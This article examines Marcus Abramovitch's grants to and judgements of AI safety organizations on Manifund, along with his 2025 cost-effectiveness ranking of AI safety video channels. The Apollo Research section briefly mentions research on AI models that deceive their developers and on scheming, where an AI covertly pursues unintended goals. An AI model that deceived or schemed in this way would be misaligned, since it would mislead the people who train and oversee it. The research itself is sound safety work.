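# Marcus Abramovitch's assessments of AI safety organizations

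## Marcus Abramovitch, Manifund and the criteria he set out in 2023

Marcus Abramovitch is a donor and part-time grantmaker in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Since 2023 he has published judgements of people and organizations in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Many of these judgements accompanied a grant, and others explain why he decided not to give.

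Manifund is a US charity and website that publishes funding proposals, grants and the reasons for them. In his profile there, Abramovitch describes himself as a former professional poker player and chemistry PhD student who runs a crypto trading fund and is "earning to give", meaning earning money in order to donate it. The job listed is out of date, as Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists him as a statistician at the AI company Mechanize. In *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (2026), Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund put his lifetime donations at about $1.5 million, more than 60% of his lifetime earnings, with most of it going to animal welfare. The money came from poker, trading, prediction markets and advising a family office.

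Abramovitch gave on a much smaller scale in 2023. *My Donations 2023* (Abramovitch, 2023) reports an official income of $45,000 and gifts of $29,003.98, of which $11,000 came from his balance of mana, the currency of the prediction market site Manifold. He also had savings and some investment income, and he warned readers not to take the ratio of gifts to income at face value. The gifts went mainly to groups that work on animals, including insects and shrimp. He left AI out because Manifund had already given him a separate budget for "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future, so his own money could go to the cause he thought most neglected. His judgements of AI safety groups that year were therefore mostly about how to give away other people's money.

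When a reader of the donation post suggested that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) still needed a lot more funding, Abramovitch answered that the area had more money than anyone knew what to do with, and that several organizations could spend far less and get about the same results. His view of the risk itself is moderate by the movement's standards. In later comments, he put the chance of doom, given human-level AI, at no more than 10%, but still counted AI risk among the most important things to work on. In his profile, he calls AI the largest existential risk at present, but he worries more than most effective altruists about engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

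Abramovitch's assessments are mostly on Manifund and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion site. The Forum has the donation post, a 2025 ranking of AI safety video channels and most of the arguments with critics, but it leaves out nearly all of the 2023 grants. The write-ups of single organizations are mostly on Manifund, often as comments of a few paragraphs on the project's own page.

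### How regranting works

Manifund gives each of its regrantors a budget of donors' money to grant at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the crypto exchange FTX, pioneered the model in 2022 and distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund started its own version in 2023 with about $2 million, including $1.5 million from one anonymous donor. It had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The donor nominated the people with the largest budgets, and Manifund's staff picked those with $50,000. Abramovitch's account on the site shows two deposits of $50,000 from that year.

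A donor gives to the charity behind Manifund and either chooses regrantors or lets the staff divide the money. Someone who wants funding posts a proposal with a budget, or a regrantor approaches them first. The two normally talk, and Abramovitch mentions calls of 45 minutes to two hours in his write-ups. If Abramovitch decides to fund the project, he commits part of his budget and publishes his reasons. Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission before paying it. Manifund can veto any grant but says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor. In 2023, it expected the process to take under two weeks, and the regrantors worked unpaid.

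The public rationale has a standard form with four headings: the main points in favour of the grant, the donor's reservations, the process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. Abramovitch is candid when he uses the form. He once explained that an odd amount was whatever he had left in his account, and told readers not to look for meaning in it. He also once disclosed that he might hire a recipient as a consultant for his business. For some grants, he writes only a short comment instead.

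These notes can also help grantees raise money elsewhere. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* credits the rationales by Abramovitch and two other regrantors with helping Timaeus, a young research group, when it applied to larger funders. A public write-up can therefore bring in more money than the grant it explains, so its accuracy matters even when the grant is small.

The launch drew objections to the choice of regrantors. One anonymous commenter pointed out that a budget had gone to the founder's partner, who had no grantmaking record. Manifund replied that the programme was partly meant to let inexperienced people build a record at small stakes, a rationale that depends on someone later reviewing that record. Another commenter argued that regrantors with similar networks would find similar projects, and Manifund conceded that the first group leaned heavily towards the San Francisco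 Bay Area.

### Track record, room for more funding and counterfactual impact

Some charity evaluation terms recur in these write-ups and in the arguments about them. An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a research group produced three good studies last year on $150,000. Those studies are its track record, meaning past work used as evidence of what it will produce. They suggest a price of $50,000 per study.

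This year other donors have already promised $150,000, and the staff have time for a fourth study but not a fifth. The group's room for more funding, the extra money it could use well beyond what it already expects, is $50,000. Now a donor gives $80,000. The last $30,000 buys nothing. Suppose also that there was a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the fourth study anyway. The counterfactual impact of the gift is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, here 0.4 of a study in expectation. The donor has paid $80,000 / 0.4 = $200,000 per study, four times what the track record suggested. (This ignores whatever the other funder does with the $50,000 it saves, which could be worth a good deal.)

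Regranting is meant to keep that 60% low. Manifund (2025) tells regrantors to look for small, local and urgent grants that the big funders have not seen, reasoning that Open Philanthropy, the large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, should already know of any organization that has raised more than $1 million. Abramovitch applied similar reasoning when he took one group "off the table" for the time being after learning that a larger funder had given it $500,000. But the four headings of the rationale do not call for a counterfactual estimate or a cost per result, and he rarely gave either in 2023.

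### GiveWell as the contrast and the later model

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that two former hedge fund employees founded in 2007, does offer such estimates. It recommends a handful of charities to donors who don't have time to investigate for themselves. GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016) sets four tests. The programme needs rigorous and ideally repeated studies behind it, and a good estimated cost per life saved or per unit of economic benefit. The charity must be able to use money beyond what it would raise without the recommendation, and it must accept a long public review, including of its failures.

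GiveWell's four top charities currently provide mosquito nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and cash incentives for infant vaccination. GiveWell directed about $427 million in its 2025 reporting year, including $124 million to those four. It estimates that the year's grants will save 86,000 lives.

Nothing like this existed for AI safety in 2023, and Manifund cited that as part of its reason for starting, saying that a longtermist donor faced "a mass of opaque, hard-to-evaluate research orgs". A forum post, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, suggests three reasons the gap has lasted: few people are skilled at this kind of analysis, publishing criticism in a tight-knit field requires tolerating backlash, and large funders gain little by showing their work to outsiders. AI safety work is also hard to evaluate because nobody can count the catastrophes that a research paper prevented, the way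 a trial can count deaths with and without bed nets.

Abramovitch and Austin later explicitly modeled their approach on GiveWell in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They admired GiveWell for making its reasoning open from the first day, so that anyone could examine the spreadsheets and change the assumptions. They also admired that global health has common units for comparing very different projects, and they proposed to find such units for AI safety.

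Abramovitch's method in 2023 was close to the opposite of GiveWell's. GiveWell tries to make a case that depends relatively little on debatable judgement calls, because such calls require knowing both the organization and its field. It grants that someone who takes the time to know a field can make an informed assessment, and it considers speculative, long-term work best suited to highly engaged donors. Abramovitch was a donor of that kind. Most of the people whose money he regranted were not, or they would have had less use for a regrantor, so they had to judge him instead of the research groups.

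### The criteria on his profile

Abramovitch sets out what he considers important in four short points, without weights or numbers.

Abramovitch wants effective altruism to become much more ambitious and entrepreneurial, and thinks too many of its members exaggerate the possible downsides of projects, which makes funders too cautious. This position is more contentious in AI safety than in, say, malaria control, because a safety project can waste money if it fails and, even if it succeeds, can speed up the development of the systems it was supposed to make safe. He knew of this worry, and guessed in a 2023 write-up that large funders were holding back for fear of seeding another "AI accelerator".

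He prefers direct work on a problem to "armchair philosophizing", because people learn new things once they start working. This seems right when the work gives quick feedback. It is harder to say how far it applies to dangers from AI systems that did not yet exist in 2023, since a researcher can work directly on deception in a weak model and learn little about deception in a strong one.

Abramovitch thinks that very smart people who share the funder's values and have proper incentives are a better bet than "a good starting idea". He adds, "I think I am a very good judge of people." He repeats the point about incentives on its own but doesn't explain it. A remark to an applicant who wanted money for a career change may show what he means. He suggested that a six-month loan would suit the case much better than a grant, presumably because a loan gives the applicant a stake in the outcome.

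From these points he draws some preferences between kinds of project. He would much sooner fund direct work to detect deception in AI systems than:

- a person who wants time to build up the skills for AI safety research,
- a "meta-org", an organization that serves other organizations or researchers, to teach independent researchers how to reason better,
- work to promote AI governance.

He would also rather fund a group building island refuges to protect some people in a global catastrophe than someone who wants to do research on a laptop for a year. He is willing to fund people in his network whom he knows to be capable and to share his values, even when he lacks the knowledge to assess their progress or the research behind the idea.

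He treated these criteria as leanings rather than rules. The same year, he put $9,000 into forecasts of the effects of AI governance policies because he thought the forecasts would be useful for decisions and the project was very cheap. So the criteria only weakly predict what he would fund in any given case, and it is hard to show that he has broken them.

### The trouble with judging people

Readers can't test Abramovitch's opinion of a founder as they can a GiveWell estimate, by replacing a figure they doubt and seeing what changes. In one 2023 rationale, for example, he wrote that he was a good judge of talent and character and that the founder "passes the bar". Some of his evidence is also ambiguous. He repeatedly credits applicants for explaining their projects clearly, which is a sign of clear thinking but also of practice at fundraising.

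Later events are of limited help in judging his grants. A bet on a person can succeed even if the project fails, because the person may do well elsewhere, so it is unclear what would count as failure. Manifund's praise for his early grants also deserves some discount, since Manifund raises money for regranting partly on the strength of those grants.

There is still a real case for the method. Manifund compares regranting to angel investing and hiring, and sums up its advice as "Fund people, not projects". Early on, there is often little to assess except the person. If a regrantor knows that someone is very able but other funders have no way of seeing it, those funders probably won't step in, so the grant has more counterfactual impact. Abramovitch made this argument for one of his smaller grants in 2023, to a researcher he knew from many earlier conversations. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*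 (2026) applies the idea to whole budgets, claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. That is plausible, though the post supports it mainly with a list of successes.

How well Abramovitch knows the person makes a large difference here. An EA Forum user described hiring decisions that had departed from the formal process, and reported that these had gone well only when the hirer and the hire had already worked together extensively. Abramovitch asked whether this basically supported "hiring people you know to be good". It does for longtime colleagues, but it gives much less support to an impression from a single call, and he has made grants on both grounds.

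Abramovitch does not claim much technical expertise. He gave $10,000 to a project that applied singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to neural networks, and wrote that he did not know the merits of the theory and was "not equipped to judge". He said of a $15,000 grant for research with brain-computer interfaces that he lacked the background in both alignment and neurotechnology, and that it was "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". He doubted that many others were qualified to judge it either.

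In such cases he relied on people who knew more. He cited endorsements from established alignment researchers for several grants, and from reviewers in a funding network for the brain-computer project. His judgments of talent therefore depended in good part on whom he chose to believe. One grant at the end of the 2023 round was $16,650 for a study of how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism. His first listed reservation was that he did not know the recipients at all and was relying on recommendations from people he trusted.

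## Grants and judgements of 2023 and early 2024

From the summer of 2023 to about the end of the year, Abramovitch made eight grants totaling $98,949 from his Manifund budget. The remaining $1,051 went back to Manifund.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom, independent research | $25,000 |
| Experiments on public responses to effective altruism | $16,650 |
| Lisa Thiergart, brain data and language models | $15,000 |
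| Developmental interpretability project, later Timaeus | $10,000 |
| Apollo Research | $9,999 |
| Forecasts of the effects of AI policies | $9,000 |
| Research on features inside language models | $8,500 |
| New directions in alignment research | $4,800 |

He received the money in two halves. The second $50,000 came within weeks of the programme's start, and Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* presents it as recognition for "excellent regrants". His account shows only two grants before that deposit, to Bloom and Thiergart. Neither had had time to do much with the money, so Manifund was rewarding his choice of people rather than results.

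### Apollo Research

Apollo Research started in May 2023 with eight people. It tests whether AI models deceive the people who train and use them. It also worked from the start on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

Abramovitch thought Apollo would be "very hard to beat". He considered the team very talented and believed several members could work at the top AI companies. He saw deception in AI systems as both tractable and the most important problem. He also thought Apollo could become a centre for AI safety in Europe and might be able to absorb more than $20 million a year within four years. This capacity mattered because he saw "productively spending lots of money" as a key barrier for effective altruist funders at the time.

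His main reservation about Apollo was its cost per person, which was high compared with other projects on Manifund. He also couldn't see why the two large funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), did not pay for everything. One of his guesses was that they were saving their cash so that others would donate in their place. He also worried that nobody had a way to agree on how much Apollo should receive. Apollo wanted to raise as much as possible, but he doubted that this was best for the movement as a whole. He suspected that there was a sum it shouldn't exceed in its first year, though he did not know how much.

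Apollo replied on Manifund that its total cost was about $200,000 per person per year, including computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. Many technical jobs at safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area started above $200,000 in salary alone. Apollo's point about accounting is fair, but it was comparing itself with other expensive organizations, which does not show whether a dollar buys more research at Apollo than from a cheap independent researcher.

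Apollo told another donor that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. This would fund the existing team for about a year, but not the new staff it wanted. Several funders had assumed that someone else had filled the gap, or had given less because they expected others to give more, which fits Abramovitch's guess that funders were waiting for each other.

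Apollo's answer on the limit was less satisfying. It estimated that it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year and $10 million to $20 million in its second, but Abramovitch had asked how much it should get when other groups also need money.

He offered to bet that a review after 18 months to two years would find Apollo outperforming a majority of grants per dollar, though he conceded that this was "very hard to operationalize". That period ended in 2025. The closest thing to such a review is Manifund's 2026 retrospective on its own grants, for which its staff had an AI model rank them. Apollo made the published list of six "top hits", but the list doesn't compare results per dollar, so the bet remains unsettled.

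Apollo still has a strong record. Manifund credits it with the first empirical evaluations for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and has grown to around forty people. Its website lists the *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) and a 2026 pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. The forecast of $20 million a year runs to 2027. At the 2023 cost per person, forty people would cost $8 million a year, though the cost per person has probably risen.

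Abramovitch wanted Apollo to be a non-profit, not a company selling audits, and he thought funding in its first few years would be pivotal for this. But in January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that a non-profit could not meet the demand for its work at scale. It reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission first, and it raised a seed round that Manifund estimates at about $20 million. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it now has a product that monitors coding agents, alongside its research on scheming. Apollo had publicly discussed the possibility of a company since 2023, so donors had some warning. Its early donations fell well short of the $5 million it said it could use, and more money might have kept it a non-profit for longer.

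Very little of this is due to Abramovitch's money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June, before any of the Manifund grants. Apollo's Manifund account shows his $9,999 next to gifts of $200,000 and $100,000. His share of this early money was about 0.4%, enough to pay one employee for 18 days. Manifund calls the Apollo grants "less exciting" than some others because they followed $2 million from larger funders.

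### Joseph Bloom and the exceptions for independent researchers

In the Apollo write-up, Abramovitch said he would much rather see someone work there than do independent research. He wanted funders to be wary of independent researchers, "with rare exceptions", until organizations like Apollo had all the money they needed. He also preferred funding a residence for people in effective altruism, which needed a new roof, to funding independent researchers, but said he would consider the residence only if he had money left over.

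Abramovitch's largest grant was to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. He gave Bloom $25,000 in July 2023, half of his budget at the time. Bloom helped maintain TransformerLens, a leading software package for interpretability, and taught at a training programme for safety researchers. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, had ranked Bloom first among the applicants in a funding network. Abramovitch thought Bloom should have at least $110,000, and that $50,000 would put him at ease for six months. His one reservation was that Bloom might get better mentorship on an established team.

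When Bloom's direction came up, Abramovitch replied that Bloom had earned the right to choose it. He could imagine an organization that formally employed people who wanted to work alone, but he preferred to fund the person doing the work. Around the start of 2024, he reported that Bloom was sending monthly updates and making good progress. He rated the grant "10/10" and promised to find more money if Bloom needed it.

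Bloom later released SAE Lens, a library for studying the features that a language model represents internally, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund says the grant enabled six months of his research, which is plausible, though $25,000 was only half of what Abramovitch thought six months required. Nanda had said that many people wanted to hire Bloom, so he would probably have found a job in the field without the grant. The money may have mattered less to his career than to his freedom to choose projects, and perhaps to the creation of SAE Lens.

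Abramovitch made another exception for Kunvar, a researcher he knew well, with a grant of $8,500 for computing and a very low salary. He expected about ten times as much interpretability research per dollar as from most projects he saw. He admitted that independent alignment work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record", and hoped the grant would lead to a place in a mentoring programme. Bloom and Kunvar, both independent researchers, together received $33,500, more than three times what Apollo got. Abramovitch's stated preference for organizations is therefore a poor guide to where his money went, although the grants don't quite contradict it, because Bloom's came before the Apollo write-up and Apollo had much richer backers.

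### The project that became Timaeus

In August 2023, Abramovitch gave $10,000 to a six-month study of developmental interpretability, which examines how structure forms inside a neural network during training instead of examining only the finished network. The researchers suspected that much of this structure forms in phase transitions, relatively sudden changes comparable to water freezing. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had not yet secured other funding.

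Abramovitch liked the low cost of the researchers and the chance to bring the mathematician Daniel Murfet into the field. He noted that a lot of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply if the underlying theory held up. His concerns were that he couldn't judge the theory and that the team didn't seem to have thought through where to take the work if it succeeded.

The study did well by its own standards. The team, by then called Timaeus, reported in Manifund's *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that it had detected phase transitions in small models. Larger models went through stages of development but without the same sharp transitions, which supports the approach but weakens the original picture of sudden change. Adam Gleave, a donor and informal adviser to Timaeus, praised the team's execution but was somewhat skeptical of such theories, because earlier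 elegant ones had explained less than people hoped.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists later grants to Timaeus of $455,000 from SFF in 2023 and of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution lists seven founders, including three whom Abramovitch had singled out in his 2023 rationale (Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden), so his judgement of people held up very well.

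Manifund also tries to quantify the success by treating Timaeus as if it were a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make Abramovitch's $10,000 worth about $530,000. The calculation assumes that all donations in a year belong to one funding round and that Timaeus gave up the same share of its impact every year.

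The 53-fold return probably doesn't measure impact. A startup's valuation reflects what investors expect to get back, whereas a research grant is money the funder expects to spend. The return will look the same even if Resolution uses its $160 million badly. The figure suggests that a large funder came to share the early donors' opinion of the team, which is some evidence in the team's favor.

Richardson (2025), who was on Manifund's staff when he wrote *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, gives a more modest estimate. He thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the regrants brought it into existence several months sooner. Hoogland agrees that it started months sooner. Abramovitch gave $10,000 of the $143,200 that came from four regrantors, so his share of that speedup was 7%. He noted that his gift took the project past a $125,000 threshold. The others eventually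 gave $133,200, which would have been enough without him, though his gift may have helped the project pass the threshold earlier.

### Lisa Thiergart's project

Abramovitch gave $15,000 to a project by Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple that combined brain scans with language models. Thiergart had co-written research showing that adding a set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal activity can steer what it writes. In the next step, described in Manifund's *Activation vector steering with BCI*, volunteers would use a keyboard and screen inside a brain scanner, and the researchers would look for a simple mathematical mapping from their brain states to the model's internal states. If they found one, they could try to steer a model towards a particular person's attitudes, or train it to evaluate things more as people do.

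The full budget was $244,000, mostly for salaries and the taxes on them. Abramovitch called the project expensive and worried that Thiergart would not work on it full-time. He meant his grant to get the project started until others helped fund it, or at least a smaller version. Few did, and her Manifund account shows a total of $30,150, about 12% of the budget.

When Abramovitch asked for news in early 2024, the project had not started and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She planned to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the funds. That was his last report on the project. He liked her honesty and was still "bullish" on her.

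Her career since then supports his opinion. Manifund lists her as director of the SL5 Task Force and former research lead of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group. In 2025, Manifund made her a regrantor, along with Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. But the experiment had not begun, so it can hardly have caused any of this. One of his best judgements of a person also concerns someone who went into governance, although he ranks that field below direct technical work in his profile.

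### The smaller grants and the Long-Term Future Fund

The other three grants totaled $30,450. The largest paid for the study of public responses to effective altruism. Abramovitch found it hard to believe that nobody had done this, but worried that people would treat the results as more conclusive than they were. He later thanked the researchers for their updates but did not discuss the findings. The $4,800 grant completed the funding for a researcher whom Nanda and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had endorsed. Abramovitch trusted Nanda's endorsement more because the Bloom grant had gone so well.

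Abramovitch supported the forecasting grant even though he thought forecasting as a whole received about ten times too much money, mainly through "blind funding" of forecasting platforms. He also thought that some forecasts just attach numbers to guesses. He made an exception for this group, whose members were working for little or no pay.

The same view probably explains his criticism of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that supports work on existential risk. He called its grant to the prediction market Manifold one of the worst it had made. "Why does it need charitable dollars?" he asked, since Manifold was a private company that already had investors. He knew Manifold well because he was one of its top traders.

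The question is a good one, because investors might have paid for the same work. But a company may have a useful project that investors won't fund because they don't expect it to be profitable. His comment does not discuss what the LTFF's money was for, so it gives readers little basis for ranking the grant among the fund's worst.

### How much of the success was his?

Appeals for new funding in 2026 cite Apollo, Bloom, Timaeus and Thiergart as successes from these grants. Together they received $59,999, or 61% of the money Abramovitch granted. That is a high success rate for small, early grants, but it depends on counting Thiergart, whose later work does not obviously stem from the funded project, and nobody defined success beforehand.

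Abramovitch's money seems to have made the most difference for Bloom, where it paid for a good part of one person's working time, and the least for Apollo and Thiergart. Timaeus falls somewhere in between, since he funded a small share of a useful head start. Crediting his money with all four would overstate its effect, but the record should encourage a donor who mainly wants to know whether he can spot able people.

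In 2023, Abramovitch offered the Shrimp Welfare Project a token $1 because his budget was for longtermist work. In making the offer, he argued that too much money was going to new charities, since people like to be "the reason" a charity exists, and too little to expanding charities that had already shown results.

### Whether existential risk groups needed money

Abramovitch's *My Donations 2023*, published in February 2024, lists no gifts of his own money to AI safety groups. He gave $8,003.98 to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, and $1,000 to the Wild Animal Initiative. He also gave $5,000 each to the Insect Institute, the Shrimp Welfare Project, Animal Ethics and the research group Rethink Priorities.

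Abramovitch worried that Rethink Priorities paid its staff quite highly, and he admired Animal Ethics for running a 40-person organization on about $200,000 a year, the same figure Apollo had given as its cost for a single employee. Animal Ethics and Apollo do very different work and hire from different labour markets, but the contrast helps explain why he thought several existential risk groups could be more frugal. He didn't name those groups, so readers couldn't check the claim.

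He commented under the post that existential risk had more money than people knew what to do with, yet the projects he gave grants to were short of it. Apollo had told him it could not afford the staff it wanted, he thought Bloom needed at least four times what he gave, and Thiergart's project stalled for lack of funds. Large funders can have unspent money while a good project waits for their approval. The Apollo write-up also suggests that he thought few organizations could use large amounts of money well, so a group that could grow to $20 million a year was especially valuable.

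Michael Dickens, another donor in effective altruism, responded to the comment in a donation post in November 2024. He called Abramovitch's write-up excellent and basically agreed, but thought that some existential risk organizations did need more money and were among the most promising. Dickens had just moved his own giving towards existential risk. He favoured AI policy over technical research, and above all advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development. Using a rough model, he estimated that policy was about three times as cost-effective as technical research, partly because he guessed that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and the world would spend only $1 billion. Both donors could be right, because Abramovitch was looking at well-known research groups and Dickens at small advocacy groups.

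AI safety has much more funding now. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to the field in 2025 and expects to donate $1 billion in 2026. Manifund also reports a lack of good opportunities for the money it expects from AI company employees, and Abramovitch was saying something similar in 2024. Yet when Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 that year, it raised only $80,680. Grants from larger funders and the UK AI Security Institute kept it running, but one of the four projects it had proposed was never attempted.

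## The 2025 ranking of AI safety video channels by cost-effectiveness

In August 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked donors for $40,000 to post short AI safety videos for 20 weeks. Trazzi hosts the podcast The Inside View and had directed a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. His Manifund proposal, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, promised one to three clips a day, mostly excerpts from interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. His pay would be $2,000 a week, or about $100,000 a year. He hoped for 6.5 to 10 million views by the end of 2025.

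Abramovitch, who had been calling for frugality since 2023, doubted that this was full-time work and asked whether Trazzi would stop posting when the money ran out. He said a grantmaker should consider both impact per dollar and the "cost to reproduce", meaning what it would cost to get the same output from someone else. He was unsure about the impact but fairly confident that college students, or effective altruists in poorer countries, could produce four to five times as much for the same money. He also disliked the idea that non-profit work should pay people their maximum earning potential.

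Trazzi replied that he spent five to six hours a day searching podcasts for clips and another two to three editing them. He said that a cheaper replacement would have to build an audience from nothing and would probably fail, and that few people understood both AI and short-form editing. Drew Spartz, who makes the YouTube channel AI Species, also thought the work took great skill, because a video that is 10% better than its rivals can get ten times the views. Abramovitch accepted that he would have to pay for a warm-up period, but still thought the average effective altruist with an interest in the topic could do the job.

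Austin Chen donated a small amount to the project. He suspected that effective altruism should pay people a lot more, and he thought donors could reasonably disagree about a project like this. His main question was whether clips of existing interviews add much.

The clips drew about 5 million views in the first four weeks of the grant, two and a half times Trazzi's best case. At $2,000 a week, they cost $1.60 per thousand views, which looks good next to the $5 to $15 he quoted for TikTok advertising. But this isn't a test of the cost to reproduce, since nobody hired the students.

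### A unit for comparing videos

During the argument, Abramovitch said he was about to start a project on impact per dollar. He and Austin Chen published it on 12 September 2025 as a ranking of ten channels, including Trazzi's podcast and TikTok account. Abramovitch later said they had planned the ranking before the TikTok proposal appeared, but he had publicly criticized the TikTok project shortly before scoring it.

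Abramovitch and Chen wanted a unit for their "GiveWell for AI safety" like the disability-adjusted life year, which counts healthy life lost to illness and early death. Chen gave a practical reason too in the Substack version: videos were among Manifund's most popular projects, and he wanted better estimates of what they achieved. They started with video because the metrics were easy to get and anyone can watch the product, whereas policy work is less visible and technical research is harder to judge. Lydia Nottingham had attempted something broader in May 2025. Her *GiveWell for AI safety*, which took about 20 hours, sorts non-profits by their approach to reducing risk but does not rank them.

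The basic unit is the viewer-minute (VM), one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch multiplied it by three ratings to get the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Most values should fall between 1 and 10.
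- Qf is the fidelity of the message, which covers both how important it is and how well the video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. If a donor would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.25.
- Qm is the agreement of the message with the rater's values, from −1 for the exact opposite of what the rater wants to say to 1 for a perfect match.

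Abramovitch estimated each channel's watch time from video views and lengths, which a script collected from YouTube. He assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video unless the creator sent him better data. He then divided the watch time by the channel's cost, counting the creator's time at market value and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors. Readers could copy the spreadsheet and enter their own ratings.

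### The results

After the quality adjustment, AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution ranked near the top, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations, which had spent about $4.4 million, ranked eighth.

The table shows the unadjusted results from the spreadsheet on the day of publication. Michael Dickens, the donor who had responded to Abramovitch's 2023 giving, listed the views per dollar that day, along with a score that averaged views and viewer-minutes. The viewer-minutes in the table are approximate because they were calculated from his two lists and scaled to match the published figure of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar for TikTok.

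| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 360 | 36 |
| AI Species | 350 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 240 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 170 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 18 | 217 |

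Abramovitch estimated, for example, that Miles's channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes over about ten years and cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. That gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. He rated the audience at 12, and the fidelity is 1 by definition. If the message also scores 1, as the comments on the ranking imply, the result is 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 = 379 QAVM per dollar. The audience rating turns one of the lowest raw figures into one of the highest adjusted ones.

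Abramovitch and Austin estimated that good channels deliver around 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, and compared this with buying attention directly. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8, as would a Super Bowl advertisement, though the Super Bowl figure rises to 24 if tripled to account for a mostly American audience. These figures leave out the cost of making the video, so the channels' real advantage is larger.

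The comparison is less decisive if the donor can choose whom to pay. Suppose a computer science student would watch Miles's videos for $25 an hour. A dollar then buys 2.4 minutes, and the student needs an audience rating of about 63 to match a channel at 150 QAVM per dollar. That rating is high but within Abramovitch's normal range, which goes up to 100.

### Errors in minutes and costs

Trazzi complained that the ranking gave his TikTok account 18 QAVM per dollar when the right figure was 389. Both numbers seem to be viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. Abramovitch gave the account a quality rating of 0.1, so 389 QAVM per dollar would have required 31 million minutes of viewing, and Trazzi later counted 4.15 million.

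They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 for the four weeks he had worked under the grant. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip, paid or not, which came to $26,000. He argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. This seems right, because unpaid time is still a resource and the creator will probably want to be paid eventually. Trazzi accepted the $26,000, but he was right in his main complaint, which was about the viewer-minutes. Abramovitch had asked for viewer-minutes, received views, and estimated the minutes himself, and his estimate was too low by a factor of about ten. The corrected figure is 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, which moves the account from last place to about fifth.

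To get four to five times as much for the money, Abramovitch's cheaper workers in the original dispute would need 640 to 800 viewer-minutes per dollar, around twice the figure for the best channel in the ranking. Low wages might make that possible, but the claim is bolder than it seemed when the account was listed at 18.

Trazzi found another large error in the figures for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The ranking divided the roughly 17 million views of the institute's whole channel by a $500,000 budget that seemed to be for its podcast alone. He counted about 1 million views for the podcast, which would cut the institute's result from 35 views per dollar to 2. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel's views and agreed that the estimate was very uncertain.

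Miles thought the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, because he had received about $300,000, not $1 million, and the script had missed his videos for Computerphile, a computing channel. With those included, he estimated 121 to 144 million viewer-minutes. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the pay Miles had given up. Under the ranking's own rules, then, most of Miles's correction to the cost doesn't apply. His correction to the viewer-minutes does, so the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of about four. Even that is too high, because a grant to Miles doesn't pay for Computerphile's costs or for building its audience.

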